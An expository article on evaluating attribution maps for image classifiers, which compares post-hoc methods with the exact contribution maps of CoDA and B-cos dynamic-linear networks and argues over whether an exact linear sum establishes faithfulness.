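# Evaluating the faithfulness and localization of explanations from dynamic-linear networks

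## Attribution maps and how they are judged

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns one number for each class it can recognize. An attribution map tries to explain one of those numbers by giving every pixel a score for how much it mattered. Researchers have mostly built such maps for networks that were not designed to be explainable. Dynamic-linear networks, chiefly the CoDA Nets of 2021 and the B-cos networks of 2022, have an architecture that allows every output to be split exactly into contributions from the pixels, and these contributions form the map. The networks' designers hold that such maps are faithful to the model, and report that they also beat the usual alternatives on the usual tests. Neither exactness nor a high score proves faithfulness without further argument, and that argument depends a good deal on how faithfulness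 is defined.

### One classifier, one logit

Suppose the photograph shows a goldfinch on a branch. The classifier returns a raw score, or logit, for "goldfinch" and for every other class, and a later step turns these logits into probabilities. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general case with an input x = (x₁, …, x_N), an output S(x) for the class in question, and a contribution Rᵢ for each xᵢ. The contributions form the attribution map when arranged in the shape of the photograph. Positive contributions, usually red on the heatmap, support the class, and negative ones, usually blue, count against it.

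Each attribution map explains a classifier's output for one class. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) show a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, also detects a cow. Their map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, and they suspect that black sheep were scarce in the training data.

### The post-hoc methods

A post-hoc method is applied to a trained network that was not designed to support it. Six such methods recur in comparisons with dynamic-linear networks.

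Input times gradient multiplies each pixel value by its gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as that value changes. The gradient is calculated through every layer, so the method covers the whole network. However, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though only x could have produced the output.

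Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, for photographs usually a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

attribution to xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise of the function. In general, the attributions add up to the output at x minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. When the baseline output is close to zero, the attributions essentially divide the output itself among the pixels. Integrated gradients also covers the whole network.

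Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, *Grad-CAM*, 2016) explains much less of the network. It uses the coarse feature maps at the last convolutional layer (14 by 14 cells each in the standard VGG classifier). It weights each map by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. It does not explain how the earlier layers turn pixels into feature maps. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that explaining only the later layers is significantly easier than explaining the full network.

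The other three methods need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), who slid a grey square across the image in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* and recorded the classifier's output at each position. A region matters if covering it lowers the class score. The resulting map also depends on the size of the square. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares.

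*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the image into super-pixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them and records the class probability each time. It then fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to those records, counting the samples nearest the original most heavily, and uses the model's weights as the super-pixels' scores. RISE multiplies the image by many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. A pixel therefore scores highly if the class score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

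Occlusion, LIME and RISE therefore cover the whole network, but only by measuring how its output changes when the image is altered. They do not show how the network computes that output.

### Networks that are linear around each input

A good deal of the later dispute turns on a fact about ordinary networks. Many of them use the ReLU, a unit that passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For any given photograph each such unit is either on or off. Take a network with one hidden layer, and let D(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then

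y = W₂D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and multiplying out gives y = W(x)x + b(x), with W(x) = W₂D(x)W₁ and b(x) = W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂. Further layers only add further factors. As long as no unit switches, D(x) stays the same and the network is affine, that is, a fixed matrix times the input plus a constant. Hein and colleagues (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, describe the geometry: the input space splits into finitely many polytopes, each an intersection of half-spaces with one half-space per hidden unit, and the network has one affine map on each.

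*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, within a linear region, each row of W(x) is the gradient of one output. Applying input times gradient to a ReLU network therefore gives the exact individual terms of W(x)x. For each output, these terms sum to the logit minus the bias b(x), which is not attributed to any pixel.

But people who looked at these maps mostly saw speckle. Ancona and colleagues noted that all the gradient-based maps they drew for one natural-image classifier varied more between neighbouring pixels than occlusion maps did. One likely cause is the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with depth. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) concludes from this that small differences between inputs can produce large differences between gradients, though it analyses randomly initialized networks. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov and colleagues (2017)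 tested a similar effect directly by moving one image a short distance in a fixed direction and plotting the gradient of the class score with respect to a single pixel along the way. The gradient fluctuated rapidly. To counter this, they averaged the maps of many noisy copies of the image, a method that *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses, with about 50 copies.

The speckle is not obviously a defect. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists several hypotheses that were current at the time. The noise could be meaningless local variation in the gradient, or informative pixels could have small gradients because the score has already levelled off, as in the one-variable example above. The noisy map could also be an accurate description of what the network does, in which case smoothing it makes it more pleasant to look at but less accurate. *Towards Designing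 Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Böhle, 2024), a thesis by the lead designer of both CoDA Nets and B-cos networks, adds that the gradient faithfully describes how the model behaves in a small neighbourhood of the input, and so which features the model is most sensitive to. These are not necessarily the features that mattered most to the decision, which is what people usually want to know.

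A dynamic-linear network computes an output exactly equal to W(x)x, where the matrix W(x) depends on the input x. The network is non-linear only because of this dependence. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix computed from that input, and W(x) is the product of these matrices. The contribution map for class j is the element-wise product of the j-th row of W(x) with x, and its entries sum exactly to the logit of class j. In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) acknowledge that this map is conceptually similar to input times gradient on a ReLU network. They claim that their networks differ by adding alignment pressure, which means that the architecture favors weights that point in the same direction as the inputs that drive the output, so that the rows of W(x) come to resemble the patterns they respond to.

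### Three things a good map might be

People who call an attribution map good may mean that it reflects how the model produced its output (faithfulness), that it falls on the object (localization), or that a person finds it convincing (plausibility). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stated the now standard distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. They warned that conflating the two is dangerous, since a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

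Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, and their attribution maps highlighted the face and hairstyle. The network had learned to use gender because 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. A map that highlighted the stethoscope would have looked more reassuring but hidden the network's reliance on gender.

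Similarly, a map can be faithful without localizing the object well. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road under it. A faithful map marks the road, which lowers any score that compares the map with a box around the car.

One method can therefore receive three separate scores. On a version of the pointing game, which checks whether the peak of the map lies on the named object, Grad-CAM reached 70.58%, against 60.30% for an earlier method. Selvaraju and colleagues also showed people a sharpened variant of the Grad-CAM maps and asked which of two objects it depicted. People answered correctly 61.23% of the time, against 44.44% for a plain gradient-based picture. To test faithfulness, they compared the maps with occlusion maps and found a rank correlation of 0.254. This was higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of older methods but still weak, and occlusion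 is itself an attribution method whose result depends on the size of the patch. Current studies routinely report the scores separately. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), for instance, measures faithfulness by deleting pixels and reports overlap with object outlines as coherence.

Faithfulness also has more than one definition. For Jacovi and Goldberg, it concerns the model's true reasoning process. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as accurate representation of the model's behavior for a particular input. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a map to identify all image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. An exact account of the arithmetic for one photograph bears most directly on the reasoning process.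 Influence is harder to establish because it depends on what the output would have been if the photograph had been different.

### Testing without an answer key

Nobody knows which pixels a trained network used on an ordinary photograph. When a map marks the leaf behind a butterfly, the network may have used the leaf, or the method may have put the score in the wrong place, and the picture alone cannot show which. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because none of the empirical tests they could think of separated a faulty method from a faulty model, or from side effects of altering the image. *XAI-Units* (2025) still describes most metrics as a rough guide to how methods compare with one another, with no unambiguous measure of absolute quality.

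What researchers have instead is a set of substitutes:

- Human studies measure whether people who see the maps can predict what the model will do, or judge it better.
- Sanity checks scramble something that a faithful map must depend on, such as the trained weights, and look for a change in the map.
- Localization tests measure how much of the map falls inside a hand-drawn box or outline or, in the grid pointing game, on the right image in a mosaic of several classes.
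- Pixel-removal tests delete pixels in order of attributed importance and track the class score.
- Remove-and-retrain tests delete the top-ranked pixels from the training images, train a new network on what remains and measure the loss of accuracy.
- DiFull, a test by Rao and colleagues, cuts each class output in a mosaic off from all images but one, so that any attribution to the others is certainly wrong.

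*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes failures that these tests have exposed. Sanity checks showed that some saliency methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters, and a remove-and-retrain benchmark placed several methods close to a random ranking of pixels. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), citing earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, notes that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with each other, and that the method one metric ranks first is often ranked last by another.

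Some of that disagreement would remain even if every measurement were correct and free of noise. Suppose a network gives "goldfinch" its full score if it detects either the beak or the wing bar. Keeping only the beak preserves the score, so the beak looks like a perfect explanation. Deleting only the beak also preserves the score, because the wing bar remains, so the beak looks irrelevant. More generally, Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of three established measures, there is a model output and a pair of explanations that the two measures rank in opposite order. They argue that the general demand for faithfulness is incompletely specified, and that whoever picks a measure has to justify what it leaves out.

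Böhle argues that dynamic-linear networks avoid much of this. The product W(x)x is equivalent to the full computation for that input, so it represents the computation faithfully without needing a substitute test to show it. But ReLU networks nearly meet the same condition. The thesis accepts this and calls their linear summaries faithful but hard to understand. Three years earlier, Böhle and colleagues had written that the contributions in a ReLU network do not seem to represent what it has learnt very well. These two judgements are hard to reconcile. If an exact sum is enough for faithfulness, the speckled ReLU map was already faithful, apart from bias terms, and CoDA and B-cos networks add a map that people can read. High scores on grids and removal tests are then useful but not needed to show faithfulness. If an exact sum is not enough, perhaps because many different maps can add up to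 the same logit or because W(x) itself changes as soon as a pixel does, then the case for faithfulness depends mostly on these scores, which are only as good as each test's assumption about where the evidence lies or what deleting a pixel should do.

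## The case that an exact linear map is a faithful explanation

Böhle and colleagues accept that a ReLU network also has an exact linear summary for each photograph. Their case therefore also requires that, in their own networks, the summary explains the entire output and training makes the summary's weights resemble the patterns the network responds to. Both claims depend on how a single unit works, which differs between CoDA Nets and B-cos networks.

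### The Dynamic Alignment Unit

An ordinary unit has one weight vector, which stays fixed after training. The Dynamic Alignment Unit, the building block of CoDA Nets, computes a new weight vector from every input x:

w(x) = g(ABx + b), output = w(x)ᵀx

If x has d entries, the matrix B reduces them to r numbers and the matrix A expands these back to d. Training determines A, B and the bias vector b. The rank r limits how many patterns one unit can store. The function g changes the length of a vector but keeps its direction. One version of g divides the vector by its length, so that w(x) has length 1, and another shrinks it a little further.

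The output equals ‖w(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weight vector w(x) and the input x. Since ‖w(x)‖ is at most 1, the output cannot exceed ‖x‖, and it equals ‖x‖ only if w(x) has length 1 and points in the same direction as x. Böhle and colleagues illustrated the effect by training a rank-3 unit to maximize its average output on 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. The main directions (eigenvectors) of the matrix AB were the three digits without the noise. Because the noise differed from copy to copy, a unit that could store only three patterns did best by storing what the copies had in common.

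Completeness still holds with the bias b, because b only affects the weight vector, which then multiplies the input. In an ordinary network, a bias adds an amount to the output that belongs to no pixel. If x = (3, 4), ABx is zero and b = (1, 0), then the weight vector is (1, 0), the contributions are (3, 0) and the output is 3. An input of zero would give an output of zero whatever the bias. However, the map does not record that the weight came from the bias.

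Calculating the length of w(x) at every position in an image is slow, so *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) describes a faster unit that has no bias and divides w(x) by an upper bound on its length rather than by the length itself. The resulting vector still has a length of at most 1.

### The B-cos unit

An ordinary unit without a bias computes the dot product wᵀx, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w). Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, went back to fixed weights but changed this formula in two ways. They scale the weight vector to length 1, written ŵ, and they raise the size of the cosine to a power B while keeping its sign:

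output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^B × sign of the cosine

One of the cosine factors, together with the sign and ‖x‖, makes up the ordinary dot product. Taking it out gives the form that matters for explanation:

output = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

A B-cos unit computes a dot product multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. When B = 1, that number is always 1 and the unit is linear. Raising B above 1 makes the unit non-linear, so a B-cos network can work without ReLUs.

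For an input x = (3, 4), a weight vector ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, the dot product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The length of x is 5, so the cosine of the angle between x and ŵ is 3/5 = 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The unit effectively applies the weight vector 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). Multiplying this by x entry by entry gives the contributions (1.8, 0), which necessarily sum to the output. This assigns 0 to the second input even though that input lowered the cosine, and the same 1.8 could be divided between the inputs in other ways.

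The weight vector (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as x. Its dot product with x is 5 and its cosine is 1, so the output is 5, the most that any weight vector can produce from this input. The contributions are (1.8, 3.2).

### From many layers to one matrix

A layer consists of many such units side by side, and stacking their effective weight vectors gives the layer's matrix. W(x) is the product of these matrices:

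output = W_L … W₂W₁x = W(x)x

For any one photograph the matrices are all just tables of numbers.

Two layers are enough to show this. The first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), with x = (3, 4) and B = 2 as before. The cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, so the outputs are 1.8 and 3.2, and W₁ has 0.6 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second layer is a single unit with weight (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of this weight with (1.8, 3.2) is 3.64 and the cosine is about 0.991, so the output is about 3.61. Multiplying the two layers' matrices gives W(x) ≈ (0.357, 0.635). The original inputs contribute about 1.07 and 2.54, which again sum to 3.61.

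One forward pass and one backward pass produce the map, provided the backward pass treats the cosine factors as constants. The same procedure explains any intermediate unit, since its output is also a matrix product times x.

Attention layers, the characteristic component of transformers, fit the same form. A transformer represents an image as a set of tokens, one vector for each patch. An attention layer computes each new token as a weighted sum of the old ones:

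new token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(X) V xⱼ

Here V is a fixed matrix, and the attention weights Aᵢⱼ(X) depend on all the tokens X. Once the layer has computed these weights for an image, only a linear step remains. *B-cos LM* (2025) applies the method to language models and treats the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, in the same way. The GELU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input, and the paper counts this factor as the weight.

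Standard components are easy to write in this form, but getting their weights to align is harder. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) lists three requirements for each layer: its output must be bounded, it must reach its maximum only when weights and input align, and its size must carry through to the final output. Ordinary attention fails all three. The matrix V and the projection after it can grow without limit, so large outputs do not require alignment, and the usual normalization of the tokens removes information about size. The paper replaces both matrices with B-cos units and normalizes the tokens only for computing the attention weights.

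In a later and larger set of experiments, reported in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) got the best results with a compromise that left V linear and used B-cos units only for the projection. Their transformers also add a learned vector to each token to mark its position. Part of the output therefore comes from these vectors rather than from pixels, and the authors acknowledge that the maps are incomplete to that extent. Their convolutional networks, whose normalization layers have no biases, avoid this problem.

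### Alignment pressure

An ordinary network can raise a logit by increasing the norm of its weights. In a CoDA or B-cos network, no unit's output can exceed the norm of its input, so the logit has an upper bound that training cannot raise. The network gets close to that bound only if the units in every layer align with their inputs.

Both kinds of network are trained with the binary cross-entropy loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For each class, it converts the logit into a probability and takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The loss for a goldfinch photograph therefore falls as the "goldfinch" logit rises and the other logits fall. Because the weights cannot grow longer, training has to turn them toward the patterns that goldfinch photographs share and other photographs lack.

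This pressure can fade too early. A logit of 6 already means a probability of 99.75%, and further alignment would hardly reduce the loss. CoDA Nets counter this by dividing the output by a constant T, the temperature. With T = 10, the same raw output of 6 becomes a logit of 0.6 and a probability of about 65%, so the loss still rewards better alignment. (The loss also adds a fixed offset to the logits, the same for every image, which the map leaves out.)

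In B-cos networks, the exponent B also controls how strongly a unit penalizes poor alignment between its weight and the input. For the input (3, 4), the poorly aligned weight (1, 0) produces 3 with B = 1, 1.8 with B = 2 and 1.08 with B = 3, while the aligned weight produces 5 in all three cases. The penalty compounds from layer to layer. If every unit on a path through ten layers passed on only 36% of its maximum, as this one does with B = 2, less than 0.004% of the possible signal would remain. Böhle and colleagues found that the signal in deeper networks decayed to nothing as they raised B, so they had to multiply each layer's output by a constant to make training work.

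They also used a two-dimensional example to show why this should make weights readable. They trained a single unit to separate a red cluster from other points, in two versions of the problem that differed only in where the other points lay. With B = 1, the best weight vector was quite different in the two versions, because a linear classifier's weights describe the boundary between the classes. With a high B, it pointed at the red cluster in both. Such a weight vector is a kind of prototype, and the unit responds to inputs that look like it.

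The experiments on photographs agree with this account. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to train the same architecture with values of B from 1 to 2.5. At B = 1 the network is piecewise linear, much like a ReLU network. As B rose, the rows of W(x) looked more like the horse or car in the photograph, and localization scores improved. This is close to a controlled comparison, although the temperature and layer scaling also differed for each B. Accuracy rose from 93.5% at B = 1 to 93.8% at 1.25, then fell to 92.4% at 2.5.

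With T = 64 and no other regularization, the linear maps of CoDA Nets trained on CIFAR-10 were exact but noisy and hard to interpret. Either a small penalty on the entries of W(x) or a higher temperature T was enough to sharpen them. Raising T from 10 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The maps were exact in all of these networks, but how readable they were depended on the training.

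### Six color channels

Since the output is a weighted sum of pixel values, a pixel whose values are all zero cannot contribute to it. In the usual encoding by red, green and blue that is the case for black. A network that has to produce large outputs would then favor bright regions, and a map of a black sheep would be blank where it matters most. Both kinds of network therefore normally receive six values for each pixel:

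[r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b]

Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The six values of a pixel always sum to 3, and the pixel's score in the map is the sum of its six contributions. The encoding removes the large bias against dark regions, although it does not treat all colors quite equally, since the vector's length is about 1.73 for black or white and 1.22 for medium grey.

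In B-cos networks, the six-channel encoding also serves to give every color its own direction. This matters because alignment depends on a vector's direction, not its length, and in the usual three-channel encoding an almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) has the same direction as a bright red one (1, 0, 0). With six channels, Böhle and colleagues can translate a row of W(x) back into colors and display it as a picture. They show only the pixels with positive contributions and make pixels with small weights transparent.

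The results show birds and buses in natural color on an empty background. A weight that aligns with a yellow pixel will come out yellow wherever it is, so the natural colors confirm that the weights have aligned with the image, as training encouraged them to. The information about the decision lies in which regions appear and how strongly.

### The argument

The designers' case has three premises.

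1. The map comes from the matrix that the network itself applies to the photograph.
2. This matrix includes the effect of every layer.
3. Training aligns the rows of the matrix with the patterns that drive the output, so people can read them.

The conclusion is that the maps are, in the words of *Optimising for Interpretability*, "faithful projections of the internal computations" and therefore good explanations.

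The first premise sets the maps apart from methods such as occlusion, LIME and RISE, which rely on a classifier behaving sensibly on masked images that look unlike anything in its training data. Computing W(x) requires only the original photograph. The second premise counts mainly against Grad-CAM. Böhle and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM explains only the last layer of a DenseNet-121, a common classifier with 121 layers. The premise also counts against explaining a transformer by its attention weights, which leave out all the other components.

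It is less clear how much the third premise adds, because the designers and their followers have described it in two ways. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* says that a contribution map accurately summarizes any dynamic-linear model, but that "this summary need not be interpretable". On this view, alignment makes an already faithful map easier to read. *FaCT* (2025), which builds explanations from learned concepts on top of B-cos networks, calls B-cos explanations faithful in the similarly modest sense that they reproduce the output logits, which the algebra guarantees.

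Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) make a stronger claim in *B-cos GNNs*, which extends the method to networks that operate on graphs. They hold that the decomposition in B-cos networks has a meaning "beyond formal exactness" which the weights of a ReLU network generally lack. For example, an ordinary unit with weight (10, 0) turns the input (3, 4) into 30, although the two vectors are poorly aligned. In a B-cos unit, a longer weight vector cannot make up for poor alignment, so a large output is a sign that the input matched a pattern the unit had learned. If this carries over to the whole network, the map shows what the network recognized as well as how the input contributions add up to the output. Two exact maps could then differ in how much they explain, which would justify preferring the B-cos map to the speckled ReLU map for reasons other than appearance.

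*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) expresses the property as a formula in which the cosine must be close to 1 if B is much larger than 1 and the output is not negligible. This holds in the limit of large B, but at B = 2.5, the highest value in the CIFAR-10 experiments, a weight with a cosine of 0.6 still produces 28% of the maximum output. The formula also describes a single unit, whereas the map comes from a product of many matrices. The evidence that the rows of this product align with meaningful patterns is empirical and consists of pictures and localization scores.

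The explanation maps evidently do more than trace the main object, since some show features that nobody would add just to please a viewer. In a B-cos DenseNet-121, several units in layer 87 responded to watermarks. Böhle and colleagues inspected the 500 images that most activated one of these units and found that it consistently responded to text in or over the image. Those images came from only a fraction of the classes, so a watermark would help the network guess the class. Maps for gondolas and golf carts sometimes covered the background too. Neither finding measures how much the predictions depended on these features.

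### The randomization check

A map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and comparing the new map with the old. One variant randomizes the weights cumulatively, layer by layer, and another randomizes only a single layer. If the map stays the same, it must reflect the image or the architecture rather than what the network learned.

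Böhle and colleagues applied the cumulative variant to a CoDA Net, resetting layers from the output back toward the input. The contribution maps changed markedly with each reset, so they passed the test. The evidence is example images, with no numerical measure of similarity.

Passing this test is necessary for a map to be faithful, but not sufficient. The test rules out maps that ignore the weights, but it does not show whether a map that depends on them puts the scores in the right place. A contribution map could hardly fail, because it contains the product of all the layers' matrices and replacing one of them changes the product. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task the network was trained for. On tasks redesigned to account for this, the plain gradient passed, and so did guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative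 values on the way back through the network. The test therefore gave no reason to prefer either method.

### The cost in accuracy

This argument applies only to dynamic-linear networks. A B-cos network's linear map explains that network, not the conventional classifier it replaces, so anyone who wants the explanation also has to accept the network's accuracy. The usual benchmark for accuracy is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

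The original CoDA Nets were never scaled to the full set of classes because training took too long. On 100 of the classes, a CoDA Net reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for the best of four conventional ResNet-50 networks that Böhle and colleagues trained in the same way.

In 2022 a B-cos DenseNet-121 reached 73.3% accuracy on the full collection, against 74.4% for the conventional version. Training it for 200 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 100, with a better schedule, eliminated the difference. But this network had 15.8 million parameters, compared with 7.9 million for the conventional one, because each neuron consisted of two B-cos units and used only the larger output. A B-cos version with 8.0 million parameters reached 73.2%. The extra calculations also made B-cos networks up to 60% slower to train and run than conventional networks of the same size.

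The 2023 experiments covered many more architectures:

| Network | Training | B-cos | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 90 epochs | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 90 epochs | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 90 epochs | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 600 epochs | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 epochs | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Vision Transformer, smallest | 90 epochs | 60.0% | 70.3% |
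| Vision Transformer, largest | 90 epochs | 75.1% | 75.8% |

Longer training raised the B-cos ResNet-152's accuracy above 80%, but the conventional ResNet-152 gained even more from a long schedule. The accuracy loss from using B-cos is small for most of the older convolutional networks and for large transformers. It is substantial for small transformers and for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Böhle and colleagues note that ConvNeXt's developers had tuned its training recipe closely to the architecture.

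At least part of the drop in performance comes from removing the biases rather than from alignment. Compared with conventional networks trained without biases for 90 epochs, the B-cos versions did about as well or better, and the B-cos ResNet-50 scored 2.4 points higher.

*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converted pretrained conventional networks into B-cos networks and then trained them further. The converted networks were as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch and often more accurate, and they needed only a fraction of the training.

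## The case that an exact sum does not establish faithfulness

Completeness is a weak constraint on a map. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with six channels has 301,056 input values, and each row of W(x) has one entry for each value. For the map to be exact, the products of these entries with the input values only have to add up to a single number, the logit. If we add a vector orthogonal to x to the row for "goldfinch", the map changes but still sums exactly to the same logit, because the added vector's products with the input values sum to zero.

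The earlier B-cos unit, with input (3, 4), weight (1, 0) and B = 2, has output 1.8, effective weight vector (0.6, 0) and contribution map (1.8, 0). The vector (4, −3) is orthogonal to the input, because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. Adding a tenth of it to the effective weights gives (1, −0.3) and the contributions (3, −1.2). Subtracting a tenth gives (0.2, 0.3) and the contributions (0.6, 1.2). All three maps sum to 1.8, but the second input has no effect on the output according to the first map, lowers it according to the second and raises it according to the third.

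Groß and colleagues call a function dynamic linear if one can write it as W(x)x, which does not narrow the choice of W(x). Any function that returns zero for an input of zero meets this requirement, because its output times x, divided by the squared length of x, always works as W(x). Each input value's contribution is then proportional to its square. With six color channels, a black or white pixel would score twice as much as a medium grey one, and the map would be the same for every class apart from a constant factor. The contributions would sum exactly to the output without explaining how the function produced it. The case for B-cos maps therefore has to rest on something more specific than the existence of an exact linear form.

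Research that derives attribution methods from axioms also shows that an exact sum does not determine the individual scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) set out to repair earlier claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties. Completeness, linearity and the rule that an irrelevant input scores zero were not enough, so the repair needed a further axiom that no score may be negative if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as overly restrictive and shows that enforcing it without a baseline leads to a contradiction. Contribution maps have no explicit baseline, but an all-zero input, which no photograph produces in the six-channel encoding, serves as one because a network without biases outputs zero for it.

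### The matrix that the layers apply

Böhle and colleagues' case depends in large part on displaying W(x) "as applied by the model", not just any exact decomposition. The example unit contains the weight (1, 0) and computes the factor 0.6, but nothing in it computes the vector (4, −3). Requiring the matrix to come from the layers therefore excludes arbitrary additions. This requirement also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness concerns the model's reasoning process.

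But the matrix records only part of what the layers do. Although the second input has no effect on the unit's dot product, it lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.6, because the cosine depends on the length of the whole input. W(x) contains the 0.6 but not how the unit computed it.

For this reason W(x) is not the gradient of a B-cos network. With the weight (1, 0), B = 2 and a positive first input, the unit's output is

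x₁² / √(x₁² + x₂²)

and its gradient at (3, 4) is (0.984, −0.288), compared with effective weights of (0.6, 0). A small increase in the second input lowers the output at a rate of 0.288, where W(x) has a zero. ReLU networks do better in this respect. Their W(x) is the gradient as long as no unit switches, so it also predicts the effect of small changes to the photograph. B-cos networks lose this property as soon as B exceeds 1.

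There is also more than one way to read a matrix off the layers. Böhle and colleagues start from the dot product ŵᵀx and fold the cosine into the weight. One could also start from the other form of the B-cos formula, ‖x‖ × cos² for B = 2 and a positive cosine, because ‖x‖ is itself the dot product of x with x/‖x‖. The effective weights would then be 0.36 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.216, 0.288) and the contributions (0.648, 1.152), proportional to the squares of the inputs. Few people would prefer this reading, because it hides the weight that the unit learned. But that preference rests on a judgement about which factor to call the weight, since both readings give contributions that sum to the same output.

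Larger networks require more such judgements. Normalization layers divide by the standard deviation, which Böhle and colleagues describe as highly non-linear and then "interpret" as a dynamic linear function. When a layer computes the standard deviation from the photograph itself, every pixel influences the divisor, but no pixel receives a score for that influence. Similarly, an image patch in an attention layer can determine which other patches the layer attends to without contributing anything through its own values.

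*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) discusses implementation invariance, an axiom requiring that networks that compute the same function receive the same map, however their layers are written. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two post-hoc methods that pass scores back through the layers, violate it. Contribution maps do too, since the function in the example has different maps depending on how a network computes it. The designers could accept this, because if an explanation should describe the reasoning process, then networks that reach the same outputs in different ways ought to have different explanations. But readers can then no longer use the map to answer questions about the function alone, such as what the output would have been for a different photograph.

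### Several exact maps for one unit

Standard attribution methods also disagree about the example unit. The following scores are an illustration worked out by hand, and not a measurement on a trained network:

| Map | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution map | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Input times gradient | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
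| Shapley values from zero | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Drop in output when only that input is deleted | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The contribution map shows how much of the output passes through each input when the weights are (0.6, 0). If the weights were frozen there, the map would perfectly predict the effect of deleting an input. But the unit recalculates its weights whenever the input changes. Deleting the second input, whose contribution is 0, raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3.

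Input times gradient describes the effect of small proportional changes. Raising the second input by 1%, from 4 to 4.04, lowers the output by about 0.0115, which is 1% of 1.152. Integrated gradients gives the same scores here because doubling the input doubles the output, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to (3, 4).

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding each input to the baseline over every possible order of adding the inputs. Adding the first input to (0, 0) raises the output from 0 to 3, and adding the second then lowers it to 1.8. In the opposite order, the second input changes nothing and the first raises the output from 0 to 1.8. The averages are 2.4 for the first input and −0.6 for the second. They divide the joint effect evenly, which makes sense if there is no reason to add one input before the other.

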